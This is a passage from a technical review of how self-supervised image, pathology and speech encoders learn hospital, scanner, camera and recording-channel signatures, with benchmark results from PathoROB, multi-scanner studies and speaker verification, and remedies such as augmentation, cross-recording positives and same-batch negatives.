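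Encoders that predicted the centre well tended to predict the cancer type well too. De Jong and colleagues therefore ask whether some of the accuracy on cancer type comes from recognising the centre. Recognising the centre can't directly explain much of that accuracy, because someone who knew only the centre could name the right cancer type for just 25% of the patches. Phikon may also have an advantage because its training images came from TCGA.

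The errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier are better evidence of harm. Such a classifier mislabels a patch when too many of the patch's neighbours belong to another class. De Jong and colleagues checked which centres those misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the mislabelled patch. The share was higher for every encoder, and it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours with Phikon-v2.

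The centre's influence also extended beyond close neighbours. Even among the most distant embeddings, patches that were farther apart were less likely to share a centre or a cancer type. On de Jong and colleagues' version of the robustness index, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and Virchow2, the only encoder for which cancer type outweighed the centre, scored 1.2.

### PathoROB

Kömen and colleagues extended this work with the PathoROB benchmark. It contains about 100,000 patches from 34 centres, in 28 tissue classes, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work. They tested 20 encoders and found that a linear classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the encoders' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, out of a maximum of 1.

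In an example from BIFOLD, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the hospital the patch came from with healthy tissue.

The average score hides large differences between datasets. Filiot and colleagues measured the index for ten encoders before fine-tuning them, including these eight:

| Encoder | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophageal cancer | Average |
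|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.858 | 0.478 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon | 0.623 | 0.011 | 0.795 | 0.476 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* gives averages within 0.011 of these for the five encoders that both papers tested.

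Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on Camelyon, where random embeddings would score 0.5. This means that 98% of the neighbours that count towards the index shared the hospital but not the tissue class. When Filiot and colleagues clustered the model's embeddings, the clusters partly matched the hospitals, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Their agreement with whether the patch contained tumour was 0.00.

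*Contrastive fine-tuning* reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 embeddings could still tell tumour from normal tissue on Camelyon with 95.5% balanced accuracy. Most neighbours of a tumour patch must therefore be tumour patches from the same hospital, which the index leaves out. The embedding groups patches by hospital first, then by tissue within each hospital. This is risky for a classifier that has no examples from the hospital where it will be used, though it is not feature suppression as Robinson and colleagues define it.

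Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a rank correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and the robustness score in Kömen and colleagues' tests. That leaves about half the variation in ranks unexplained. Larger datasets also usually come from more hospitals, so the cause may be the variety of the data rather than the amount. Phikon-v2 learned from 460 million patches and Phikon from 40 million, but the two have almost the same PathoROB average, and Phikon-v2 scored lower on de Jong and colleagues' index.

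Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the hospital's influence without retraining the encoders. Stain normalisation recolours the images to make their staining more alike, and batch correction adjusts the finished embeddings. According to BIFOLD, these methods reduced hospital-driven errors substantially but not completely. Ebbert and Della Corte report that even the two together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. Stain normalisation changes colour but does not explicitly correct differences in resolution or compression.

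Batch correction may work as well as it does because each scanner adds roughly the same vector to every embedding. Filiot and colleagues plotted H-optimus-0's embeddings of the same 225 patches from seven scanners in two dimensions. The seven clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions, as a constant shift would produce. Subtracting each scanner's shift would then remove much of the difference between scanners. They doubt that it would remove all of the difference, because the encoder becomes good at matching patches across scanners only in its last few layers. This evidence is indirect, since they did not test such a correction.

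### The same slides on five scanners

To isolate the effect of the scanner, Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 breast-tumour slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. The scanners were two different Grundium models, one Philips, and two Hamamatsu devices of the same model. The researchers tested 14 encoders without retraining them.

In one test, they averaged the embeddings of all patches from a slide and looked for the most similar slide among the scans from another device. A random guess would find the same slide 0.26% of the time. Between one Grundium scanner and the Philips, CONCHv1.5 found the same slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu devices, every encoder was nearly perfect. The failures therefore come from differences between scanner models, not from rescanning.

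An ordinary network trained on photographs placed scans of the same slide closer together than any other encoder did. But it placed all slides close together, so it was among the worst at finding the right slide.

Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on 825 breast tumours from TCGA to predict tumour grade and three receptor markers that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2). The AUC was mostly similar on all five scanners, although with most encoders grading was less accurate on one Grundium scanner. But for most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities for the same slides were systematically higher on one scanner than on the other.

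These two results are compatible because the AUC depends only on how the slides rank. Suppose a linear classifier with weights *w* and intercept *b* turns an embedding *h* into a probability through the logistic function σ, and the second scanner adds the same vector *d* to every embedding:

$$\sigma(w^\top (h + d) + b) = \sigma(w^\top h + b + w^\top d)$$

Because the extra term *w*ᵀ*d* is the same for every slide, it moves every probability in the same direction without changing the ranking or the AUC. If the term equals 1, a probability of 40% becomes 64%, which changes the predicted class at a threshold of 50%. The formula is only an approximation of Thiringer and colleagues' classifiers, which also learned how much weight to give each patch.

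They describe the problem as poor calibration, although they compared the predicted probabilities between scanners, not with how often the predictions were right. But if the average probability for the same slides differs between two scanners, at most one of the averages can match the true rate.

The classifiers' yes-or-no answers also varied across the five scanners. Agreement ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier can give consistent answers and still be inaccurate. The network trained on photographs gave fairly consistent answers on HER2 but predicted it poorly, probably because only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive and it nearly always answered negative.

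*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reported more favourable results, but they are compatible with such shifts in predicted probability. The study mainly measured accuracy, which changes only when a shift moves a slide's probability across the classification threshold.

### Nine slides from one hospital

Signatures can also differ between slides from the same hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte's benchmark contains 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, one per patient, all from one Dutch institution. Experts labelled the tissue benign or Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, with higher numbers meaning more abnormal glands. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

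Ebbert and Della Corte tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on patches from slides in its training data and on patches from a slide left out of it. They also measured how accurately they could identify a patch's slide from its embedding. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Encoder | Pattern, familiar slide (%) | Pattern, new slide (%) | Naming the slide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6 | 59.7 | 90.3 |
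| UNI | 76.7 | 51.9 | 84.6 |
| Virchow | 71.5 | 50.8 | 80.7 |
| Phikon | 74.6 | 47.7 | 84.6 |
| UNI2 | 71.5 | 47.6 | 85.0 |
| Virchow2 | 71.8 | 47.2 | 81.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 85.0 |

Phikon was trained with iBOT, and Ebbert and Della Corte report that the other encoders were trained with DINOv2. Every encoder did 20 to 27 percentage points worse on new slides. They interpret this as a sign that the embeddings capture the slide more than the disease.

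Part of the drop occurs simply because the slides contain the patterns in very different proportions. Going by the patch counts in the paper, always predicting a slide's most common pattern would be right for about 55% of its patches on average. A classifier tested on a new slide has no information about that slide's proportions, and always predicting pattern 4, the most common one overall, would be right about 46% of the time. A difference of nine points would therefore arise without any slide signature. The 46% baseline also makes the results on new slides look worse, because six of the seven encoders beat it by at most six points.

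Each slide comes from a different patient, so the slide signature can also include real features of that patient's tissue, alongside technical differences. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, made the slide easiest to identify and also did best on new slides. With only nine slides, small differences between the encoders mean little.

### Contrastive and self-distilled encoders

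Four of Thiringer and colleagues' 14 encoders had contrastive training. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 learned to match images with text, while CTransPath and RetCCL learned by comparing images with each other. Seven others (UNI, UNI2-h, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, Phikon-v2 and Prov-GigaPath) were trained with some form of DINOv2. H0-mini is a small network trained to imitate H-optimus-0 and to be more robust. The developers of H-optimus-1 have not published its training objective, and the network for photographs learned from labels.

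CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were among the most robust encoders on nearly every measure. CONCH was first trained with iBOT on 16 million image patches, then with a contrastive loss and a caption-writing task on more than 1.1 million captioned images from medical papers. In the contrastive loss, the positive for an image is its caption, which seldom identifies the scanner. By the mutual-information argument given earlier, encoding the scanner would therefore hardly help to match the two.

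The training data could also explain the difference. Images from many medical papers are more varied than slides from a few hospitals, and Thiringer and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the two causes. The closest to a controlled comparison is between UNI and CONCHv1.5, which started from UNI's weights before its training on text. When the same slide was scanned on different scanners, UNI's embeddings were among the furthest apart and CONCHv1.5's were among the closest. The added training helped, but it changed both the objective and the images.

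In PathoROB, too, BIFOLD lists image-text encoders among the best, but their advantage over good image-only encoders is small. Grisi and colleagues' software for their distance-based score, *croma*, includes a ranking of 25 pathology encoders on PathoROB images, with CONCHv1.5 fifth and CONCH level with Virchow2. On Camelyon, CONCH and Virchow2 have the same median score of 0.20, but CONCH does worse on the worst tenth of images, averaging −0.20 compared with −0.11 for Virchow2.

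Encoders trained with an image-only contrastive loss were not reliably more sensitive to the scanner than self-distilled encoders. CTransPath was no less robust overall than the newer self-distilled encoders, and its classifiers' predictions were among the most consistent across scanners on every task except HER2. RetCCL did poorly on most tasks despite a similar amount of training data. Thiringer and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since CTransPath combines a convolutional network with a transformer and RetCCL is purely convolutional. This remains a guess because the two also used different contrastive objectives.

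*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) plotted five encoders and found that slides clustered by scanner for all except UNI, but its numerical tests showed that UNI was affected too. UNI also did poorly on the Stockholm data, which is another reason not to judge an encoder from a plot alone.

Robust encoders may not have to be less accurate. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were not among the best at predicting markers and grade in Thiringer and colleagues' tests, but the differences between most encoders were within the margin of error. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* covered a wider range of tasks, including prognosis, and found that CONCH performed best overall, closely followed by Virchow2. CONCH's lead was smaller when training examples were few or the condition to be predicted was rare.

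## What has been found in photographs and speech?

Some of the earliest examples of technical shortcuts were found in photographs, and researchers have since compared dozens of image encoders trained in different ways. Speech has been tested more cleanly, because one research group trained models with several methods on the same recordings and then changed only the positive pairs.

### Lenses and colour histograms

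In 2015, Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network on unlabelled photographs to predict which of eight positions one patch of an image occupied relative to a neighbouring patch. The task was meant to teach the network how the parts of objects fit together, but it could also be solved using chromatic aberration. A camera lens bends each colour of light by a slightly different amount, so one colour channel, usually green, appears slightly shrunk towards the centre of the image. The network could use this effect to locate each patch in the frame, and so work out their relative position without recognising anything in them. Doersch and colleagues countered this by dropping two of the three colour channels at random, or by shifting green and magenta towards grey.

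The colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues suspected in SimCLR is less purely technical. The colours of a photograph depend on the camera's white balance, but also on whether the picture shows a meadow or a beach, so the strong colour distortion they applied removes some content along with the camera's trace. In both cases, the remedy was to alter the images and leave the training task unchanged.

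### Camera and compression traces in 47 encoders

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how much 47 existing encoders retain about how a photograph was taken and stored. Twenty-four had learned to match images with their captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does, 11 had learned from object labels, and 12 had learned from images alone. Of those 12, only the three MoCo v3 models learned by contrasting images with each other. The other nine are DINO or DINOv2 models, which Ramos and colleagues also describe as contrastive.

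The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict metadata from the frozen embeddings. Some of the metadata described processing they had applied to the images: six JPEG compression settings, three degrees of sharpening, three image sizes and four methods of interpolating pixels during resizing. Many of these changes are hard or impossible to see.

Image-text encoders retained the most information about how photographs had been processed. The best of them identified the compression, sharpening and resizing of ImageNet photographs with more than 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Many encoders trained with labels also did well, mostly those with the ConvNeXt architecture. Encoders trained on images alone generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

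Other metadata came from the camera, such as its maker, model, exposure and focal length. For these, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. People use different cameras for different subjects (a long lens suggests birds, for example), so the researchers masked the central 95% of each image, which left too little to recognise the subject. With nine camera makers, guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Every image-text encoder exceeded 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%. Some encoders trained with labels stayed below 20%, and none of those trained on images alone exceeded 30%. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that the subject reveals some information about the camera.

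The camera also affects which embeddings lie close together. The table shows, for six encoders, how many of a photograph's nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone).

| Encoder | Training | Same type, 10 neighbours (%) | Same type, 50 neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images and captions | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 59.0 | 56.4 |
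| MoCo v3 | Images only, contrastive | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Object labels | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images only, self-distillation | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| ViT-H | Object labels | 53.1 | 52.4 |

CLIP's result differs clearly from those of the other five, which are close together. The images were not masked in this test, so some of the agreement may come from smartphone owners photographing similar things. MoCo v3 grouped photographs by camera more than DINOv2 did, as expected from the shortcut argument, but the two were also trained on different image collections.

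### When the camera competes with the content

To measure the harm, Ramos and colleagues classified test photographs by their nearest neighbours among labelled images, and varied how they processed those images. For each test photograph, they could process labelled images of the correct class with one setting and those of all other classes with another.

| Images of the correct class | Images of other classes | Effect on accuracy |
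|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test photograph | Same | Baseline |
| Different | Different | Usually slightly lower |
| Random | Random | Usually slightly lower |
| Same | Different | Higher for sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same | Lower for sensitive encoders |

The second row is the usual robustness test, in which the new images differ from all the old ones. It hardly reveals the problem, because a mismatch that affects every class equally doesn't favour any of them. The problem appears when processing and class are linked, as in the last row. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, and encoders trained on images alone were the least. The setups in the last two rows are extreme, since they require a specially prepared training set for every test photograph.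 They are closer to a laboratory in which one plate holds most examples of one treatment than to an ordinary photo collection.

To test the effect of camera type, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find its partner. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. The gap was largest for image-text encoders, where a model could fall from nearly perfect in the easier condition to below 85% in the harder one. This is a substantial effect, because the right answer showed the same object from almost the same position and viewers would normally ignore the difference between cameras.

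### Why image-text encoders retain so much

Image-text encoders retained the most information about the camera and the compression. The mutual-information argument implies that they should retain less than encoders that match two crops of one photograph, because a caption rarely identifies the camera or the compression.

Ramos and colleagues attribute this to augmentation. MoCo v3 and DINO are trained on images with heavy colour distortion and blurring, which make compression and sharpening unreliable cues, whereas CLIP is not. To test this explanation, they trained a CLIP-type model on 15 million captioned images, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, once from scratch and once starting from an existing model. With the augmentations, image processing could be predicted much less accurately and had much less influence on classification. The reduction in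 camera information was smaller and less consistent.

Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP also trains without heavy augmentation yet encodes less about compression than other image-text models do. Its training data differ from CLIP's, and so does its loss, which scores each image-caption pair separately. Captions may also be correlated with the camera, because one photographer or website tends to use the same equipment and the same style of caption. Information about the camera would then help a model match images to captions. Ramos and colleagues did not test this, and they say they cannot identify the cause with certainty.

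By contrast, CONCH, the pathology encoder trained on captions, was robust to changes in scanner, perhaps because its earlier self-distillation on augmented images had removed some of the information about the scanner.

ConvNeXt models were trained on object labels and still encoded much about how the images were processed, so an encoder can retain technical traces without a loss that directly rewards them. But the 47 encoders differ in data, architecture and augmentation as well as loss, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

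### Two segments of one recording

Speaker verification means deciding whether two pieces of speech come from the same person. Contrastive methods for this task usually cut two short segments from one utterance and use them as a positive pair. Both segments share a speaker, but they also share the microphone, room, background noise and audio compression, which engineers together call the channel. Tao, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Training of Speaker Encoder with Multi-Modal Diverse Positive Pairs*, add that the speaker's mood and the topic are usually the same too.

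The standard training set, VoxCeleb2, contains 1,092,009 utterances by 5,994 celebrities, taken from 145,569 YouTube videos. On average, there are about 7.5 utterances per video and 24 videos per speaker. If every video supplied the same number of utterances, only about one anchor in 660 would have a negative from its own video in a mini-batch of 256 random utterances. An encoder that recognised only the video would therefore reduce the loss from 5.55 to almost zero.

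Recognising the voice would work slightly less well than recognising the channel, because about one anchor in 24 has a negative by the same speaker. The voice cannot separate that negative from the positive, while the channel usually can. Each video normally contributes a single speaker, whereas one plate in a cell screen holds hundreds of treatments. An encoder that groups utterances by video therefore also appears to group them by speaker, until it has to match one person across two videos.

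### Noise, reverberation and adversarial training

The usual remedy is to add background noise and simulated room echo to each segment separately. Huh, Heo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition*, measured how much this helps using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Guessing would give 50%. Their contrastive encoder's rate was 25.4% without augmentation, 14.7% with noise and 9.6% with noise and echo. Crowdworkers who listened to a sample of the same test pairs had an error rate of 26.5%, and four researchers in the field had 15.8%.

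Huh and colleagues then added an adversary, a small classifier that predicts from the embeddings of two segments whether the same noise and echo were added to both. The encoder learns to make this prediction fail through gradient reversal, as in the RxRx1 experiment. The error rate fell from 9.56% to 8.65%, a clear difference given that repeated runs varied by less than 0.2 points. On a separate set of distant-microphone recordings, it fell from 5.65% to 4.96%.

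The gain is modest, probably because the adversarial classifier learns to distinguish only simulated channels. Both segments in every pair come from the same real microphone and room, so the encoder is never penalised for encoding differences between real channels.

### Positives from other recordings

A more direct remedy is to take the positive from another video of the same speaker. This requires speaker labels, so it is impractical for unlabelled data, but it shows how much accuracy is lost when the positive comes from the same recording. Lepage and Dehak (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, did this for five methods with the same small encoder network. Three of them, SwAV, VICReg and DINO, use no negatives. SwAV learns by clustering, and VICReg keeps the components of the embedding varied and uncorrelated. The table gives equal error rates in per cent.

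| Method | Same utterance, no augmentation | Same utterance, augmented | Other video, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 23.11 | 9.05 | 3.66 |
| MoCo | 20.27 | 8.49 | 3.73 |
| SwAV | 30.29 | 11.82 | 8.17 |
| VICReg | 30.02 | 11.33 | 6.63 |
| DINO | 28.91 | 6.04 | 4.71 |

Augmentation slightly raised the error rate of an encoder trained directly on speaker labels, from 2.33% to 2.95%, while every method in the table depended heavily on augmentation. Training on labels already requires the encoder to group recordings of one speaker from many rooms and microphones, so simulated rooms add little.

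The problem also affects non-contrastive methods, which train without negatives. They had even higher error rates without augmentation, and they too improved when the positive came from another video. But the two contrastive methods improved the most, with error rates falling by 60% and 56%, compared with 41% for VICReg, 31% for SwAV and 22% for DINO.

Part of that difference comes from the projection head. SimCLR and MoCo worked better on speech without one, so the table shows their results without it. When SimCLR had a projection head, its error rate fell from 10.91% to 6.19%, a 43% reduction, about the same as VICReg's. DINO's small gain is also hard to attribute to its loss alone, because its training used more varied augmentation and longer segments.

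*Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling* (Lepage and Dehak, 2025) reports the same pattern with a larger encoder. Positives from other videos lowered SimCLR's error rate from 6.30% to 1.72% and DINO's from 3.07% to 2.36%. Training on speaker labels gave 1.34%. SimCLR went from far behind DINO to ahead of it, so comparisons between methods can depend on how the pairs were chosen.

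Removing the channel may account for only part of the gain. Two videos of one person also differ in topic, mood and sometimes the person's age, and an encoder that learns to ignore these differences will also recognise speakers better.

Lepage and Dehak therefore also measured how closely the embeddings follow speakers and videos. They sorted the embeddings into 1,251 clusters, one for each speaker in the test collection, and computed

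$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\text{clusters}, \text{speakers})}{\mathrm{NMI}(\text{clusters}, \text{videos})}$$

where NMI is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Taking positives from other videos raised this ratio by 8% on average. That sounds small, but the ratio has a narrow range. If every speaker had 18 equally common videos, clusters that matched the speakers perfectly would score only 1.20. Clusters that kept each video whole but never put two videos of one speaker together would still score 0.72.

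### Finding those positives without labels

In *SSPS*, Lepage and Dehak (2025) use the shortcut itself to find better positives. They assume that ordinary training first groups utterances by recording, and that different recordings of the same speaker then end up near each other.

1. The encoder trains in the usual way, with both segments from one utterance.
2. A program computes an embedding for every utterance from a longer segment without added noise, and sorts these embeddings into 25,000 clusters.
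3. For each anchor, it finds the cluster closest to the anchor's own and draws a random utterance from it as the positive.
4. Training continues for 20 more passes through the data, and the program repeats the clustering before each pass.

In preliminary tests with the small encoder, the error rate was lowest, at 5.80%, when positives came from a neighbouring cluster. It was 9.41% with ordinary positives and 7.30% with positives from the anchor's own cluster, many of which probably came from the same video. Drawing positives from the 50 nearest utterances gave 8.15%. About half of those utterances came from the anchor's speaker, and about a quarter came from the anchor's own video.

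With the larger encoder, the method lowered SimCLR's error rate from 6.30% to 2.57%, most of the way to the 1.72% achieved with true labels. DINO's fell from 3.07% to 2.53%. Lepage and Dehak chose the number of clusters on the same test pairs, so these error rates may be slightly too low. But SimCLR's error rate also roughly halved on two much larger sets of pairs, from about 6.9% to 3.1% and from about 11.1% to 5.6%.

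The method can pair only recordings that the encoder already places fairly close together. If a speaker's phone calls and studio interviews start far apart, it will not pair them.

Tao and colleagues used faces to help match voice recordings of the same person made under different conditions. They trained a voice encoder and a face encoder together on video clips, and clustered the clips using both embeddings. Because changing the microphone doesn't alter the face and changing the lighting doesn't alter the voice, each can help find matches that the other would miss. Training started with every clip in its own cluster, and the program halved the number of clusters whenever accuracy stopped improving. The error rate for voices alone fell from 7.60% to 2.89%, but this was measured on the same pairs used to decide when to halve the clusters.

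Tao and colleagues used true speaker labels to give each anchor one fixed positive from the same speaker, and compared positives that were similar to the anchor with positives that were very different from it. The very different positives gave clearly better results, which supports the view that variety within a pair matters, not only the number of pairs.

Lepage and Dehak's 2026 review compares published methods on the same test pairs. The encoders differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

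| Method | What it changes | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR with a consistency term | Pulls clean and noisy versions of an utterance together | 8.28 |
| SimCLR with adversarial training | Penalises channel information | 7.36 |
| Cluster-aware DINO | Positives from the anchor's cluster | 3.59 |
| Voice and face clustering | Positives from other videos | 2.89 |
| SimCLR with neighbouring clusters | Positives from other videos | 2.57 |
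| DINO with neighbouring clusters | Positives from other videos | 2.53 |
| DINO with pitch changes | Stronger augmentation | 2.51 |
| SDPN | Targets used in self-distillation | 1.80 |

Changing the positives helped contrastive methods far more than penalising channel information did. The advantage is less clear for self-distillation, where stronger augmentation did as well as changing the positives, and changing the training targets gave the best result.

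Error rates fall further if researchers treat the clusters as speaker labels and train a new encoder on them, usually over several rounds. The best such system reached 0.99%, compared with 1.34% for Lepage and Dehak's encoder trained on true labels, but it started from a large model already trained on a lot of other speech. Lepage and Dehak still regard channel information as the main bottleneck for training without labels. The remedies in the table don't change how negatives are chosen, but Tsai and colleagues did so in an experiment on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

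## Why should negatives from the same batch help?

Most of the speech methods above changed the positives. Researchers can also change the negatives by drawing all of them from the anchor's own batch, which removes the reward for encoding the batch. This requires only a record of which batch each sample came from.

### The four plates again

In the earlier example, an anchor's 256 candidates came equally from four plates. Suppose instead that all 256 come from the anchor's plate, with the four phenotypes still equally common.

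| What the encoder captures | Loss, candidates from all four plates | Loss, candidates from the anchor's plate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| Plate only | 4.16 | 5.55 |
| Phenotype only | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Plate and phenotype | 2.77 | 4.16 |

Knowing the plate no longer rules out any candidates, while knowing the phenotype rules out as many as before. The lowest loss is higher in the last column than in the middle one because the task is harder, not because the embedding is worse.

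The reward for encoding the plate shrinks gradually as more candidates come from the anchor's plate. If a fraction *q* of the candidates come from that plate, encoding it lowers the loss by −ln *q*, which is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *q* is 0.9. Including a few candidates from other plates therefore restores only a little of the reward.

Negatives from the same plate help only if the content varies within each plate. If each phenotype occurred on only one plate, all 256 candidates would share the anchor's phenotype, and encoding it would not reduce the loss either.

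### Every optimal encoder suppresses what the candidates share

Robinson and colleagues extend this reasoning from the loss to the embedding. Their Proposition 2 shows that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in each comparison have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. The shared value may change from one comparison to the next. Proposition 1 established only that some optimal encoders suppress a given feature.

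With the plate as the shared feature, the proof goes as follows.

1. The total loss is an average of separate losses, one for each plate. An encoder that minimises all of them at once also minimises the total.
2. On any one plate, the loss is lowest when the two views of each image have the same embedding and the embeddings of different images cover the sphere evenly.
3. An encoder can achieve this on every plate at once. Each image reveals its plate, so the encoder can use a separate mapping for each plate.
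4. Every optimal encoder must therefore cover the sphere evenly on every plate. The distribution of embeddings is then the same for all plates, which is the definition of suppression.

Like Proposition 1, Proposition 2 assumes unlimited negatives and independent features whose values are spread evenly over a sphere. It also assumes that different feature values produce different images, and that the augmentations never make two different images identical. A plate label with four values is not spread evenly over a sphere, but this matters less than it did for Proposition 1 because the proof needs only the other features to be spread evenly. The encoder can then use one of them to fill the sphere.

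Independence is a more serious restriction because it requires every plate to have the same mix of content. If one plate held only treated cells and another only untreated ones, an optimal encoder would still spread each plate's cells evenly over the sphere, which would suppress information about the treatment as well as the plate.

### Conditional InfoNCE

Tsai and colleagues reached a similar method from information theory. They wanted to maximise *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), the information that the embeddings *X* and *Y* of two views share once the unwanted variable *Z* is known. Their loss, conditional InfoNCE, uses *n* pairs that all have the same value *z* of that variable, and satisfies

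$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(x_i, y_i, z)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(x_i, y_j, z)}}\right] \le I(X; Y \mid Z)$$

Here *s* is the score the model gives to a pair. Training maximizes the left-hand side, which equals ln *n* minus the usual contrastive loss, so the inequality is the earlier mutual-information bound with all candidates taken from one batch.

The derivation compares two distributions of pairs within a batch. In *P*, the two items are views of the same sample, and in *Q* they are independent draws from the batch.

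1. The divergence between the two, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), is a standard measure of how much they differ. For any function *t* of a pair, it is at least E<sub>P</sub>[*t*] − E<sub>Q</sub>[*e*<sup>*t*</sup>] + 1.
2. Tsai and colleagues choose *t* to be the logarithm in the formula above, so *e*<sup>*t*</sup> is the fraction inside it.
3. Under *Q*, the supposed positive is just another random item from the batch, so all *n* candidates are interchangeable. Their *n* fractions add up to *n*, so the average fraction is 1.
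4. The last two terms in step 1 therefore cancel, leaving *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) ≥ E<sub>P</sub>[*t*]. Averaged over batches, the left side of this inequality is *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) by definition.

The result holds for any number of candidates. Same-batch negatives thus remove *H*(*Z*), the batch's share of the mutual information, from the target.

Conditional InfoNCE gives the scoring function the value of *Z* as an extra input, which makes it more complex. The weak version omits this input and uses a score *s*(*x*, *y*). It is simply ordinary InfoNCE with all candidates from one batch. A score that ignores *Z* is a special case of one that may use it, so

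$$\text{weak version} \le \text{conditional InfoNCE} \le I(X; Y \mid Z)$$

where each name stands for the highest value that the objective can reach. If the views themselves reveal the batch, the weak version can do as well as the full one, because the scoring function can work out *Z* from *x*.

Neither objective penalises batch information in the embedding. An encoder that keeps plate information scores the same as one that discards it, provided both capture the content equally well.

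### Tests on speech and photographs

Tsai and colleagues tested both versions on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks read by 251 people. The anchor summarised the speech up to some moment, the positive was the encoder's output slightly later in the same recording, and the negatives came from other recordings. For same-speaker negatives, each mini-batch contained recordings of a single speaker, and the next used another speaker. Another variant drew all candidates from one recording, which holds the microphone and room constant as well as the speaker. They then used linear classifiers to predict the phoneme (the speech sound, such as *b* or *p*) and the speaker from the frozen embeddings.

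| Source of the negatives | Loss | Phoneme accuracy (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any speaker | InfoNCE | 63.6 | 93.4 |
| Same speaker | Conditional | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Same speaker | Weak | 63.8 | 72.0 |
| Same recording | Conditional | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| Same recording | Weak | 64.2 | 72.3 |

Same-speaker negatives lowered speaker accuracy by about 22 points, to 71.2%, and slightly improved phoneme accuracy. That is still far above the 0.4% expected from guessing, so the representations kept a lot of speaker information. The weak version lowered speaker accuracy almost as much as the full one, so nearly all of the reduction came from changing the negatives.

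Some speaker information may remain because it helps with the task even when all candidates have the same voice. A vowel sounds different when different people say it, so an encoder may need to account for the voice to recognise the vowel. The experiment did not test this explanation.

An earlier experiment by van den Oord and colleagues suggests that only some negatives need to come from the same speaker to keep phoneme accuracy high. Accuracy was 65.5% with same-speaker negatives and 64.6% with mixed-speaker negatives, some of which came from the anchor's own recording. Excluding negatives from that recording reduced accuracy to 57.3% with mixed speakers, but only to 64.6% with the same speaker. Each mini-batch on a processor held eight recordings, so about an eighth of the possible mixed-speaker negatives came from the anchor's recording, and these were enough to prevent most of the loss.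 Van den Oord and colleagues did not report how the choice of negatives affected speaker accuracy.

The effect on speaker information can be much larger when the encoder has limited room for information. Van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020), in *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*, replaced each output vector with the nearest of 512 learned codes. They measured speech content by the error rate in deciding which of two short sound sequences matches a third spoken by someone else, where guessing would give a 50% error rate.

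| Encoder | Negatives | Speaker accuracy (%) | Speech error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With codes | Mixed speakers | 80.3 | 36.2 |
| With codes | Same speaker | 47.4 | 13.4 |
| Without codes | Same speaker | 99.7 | 16.4 |

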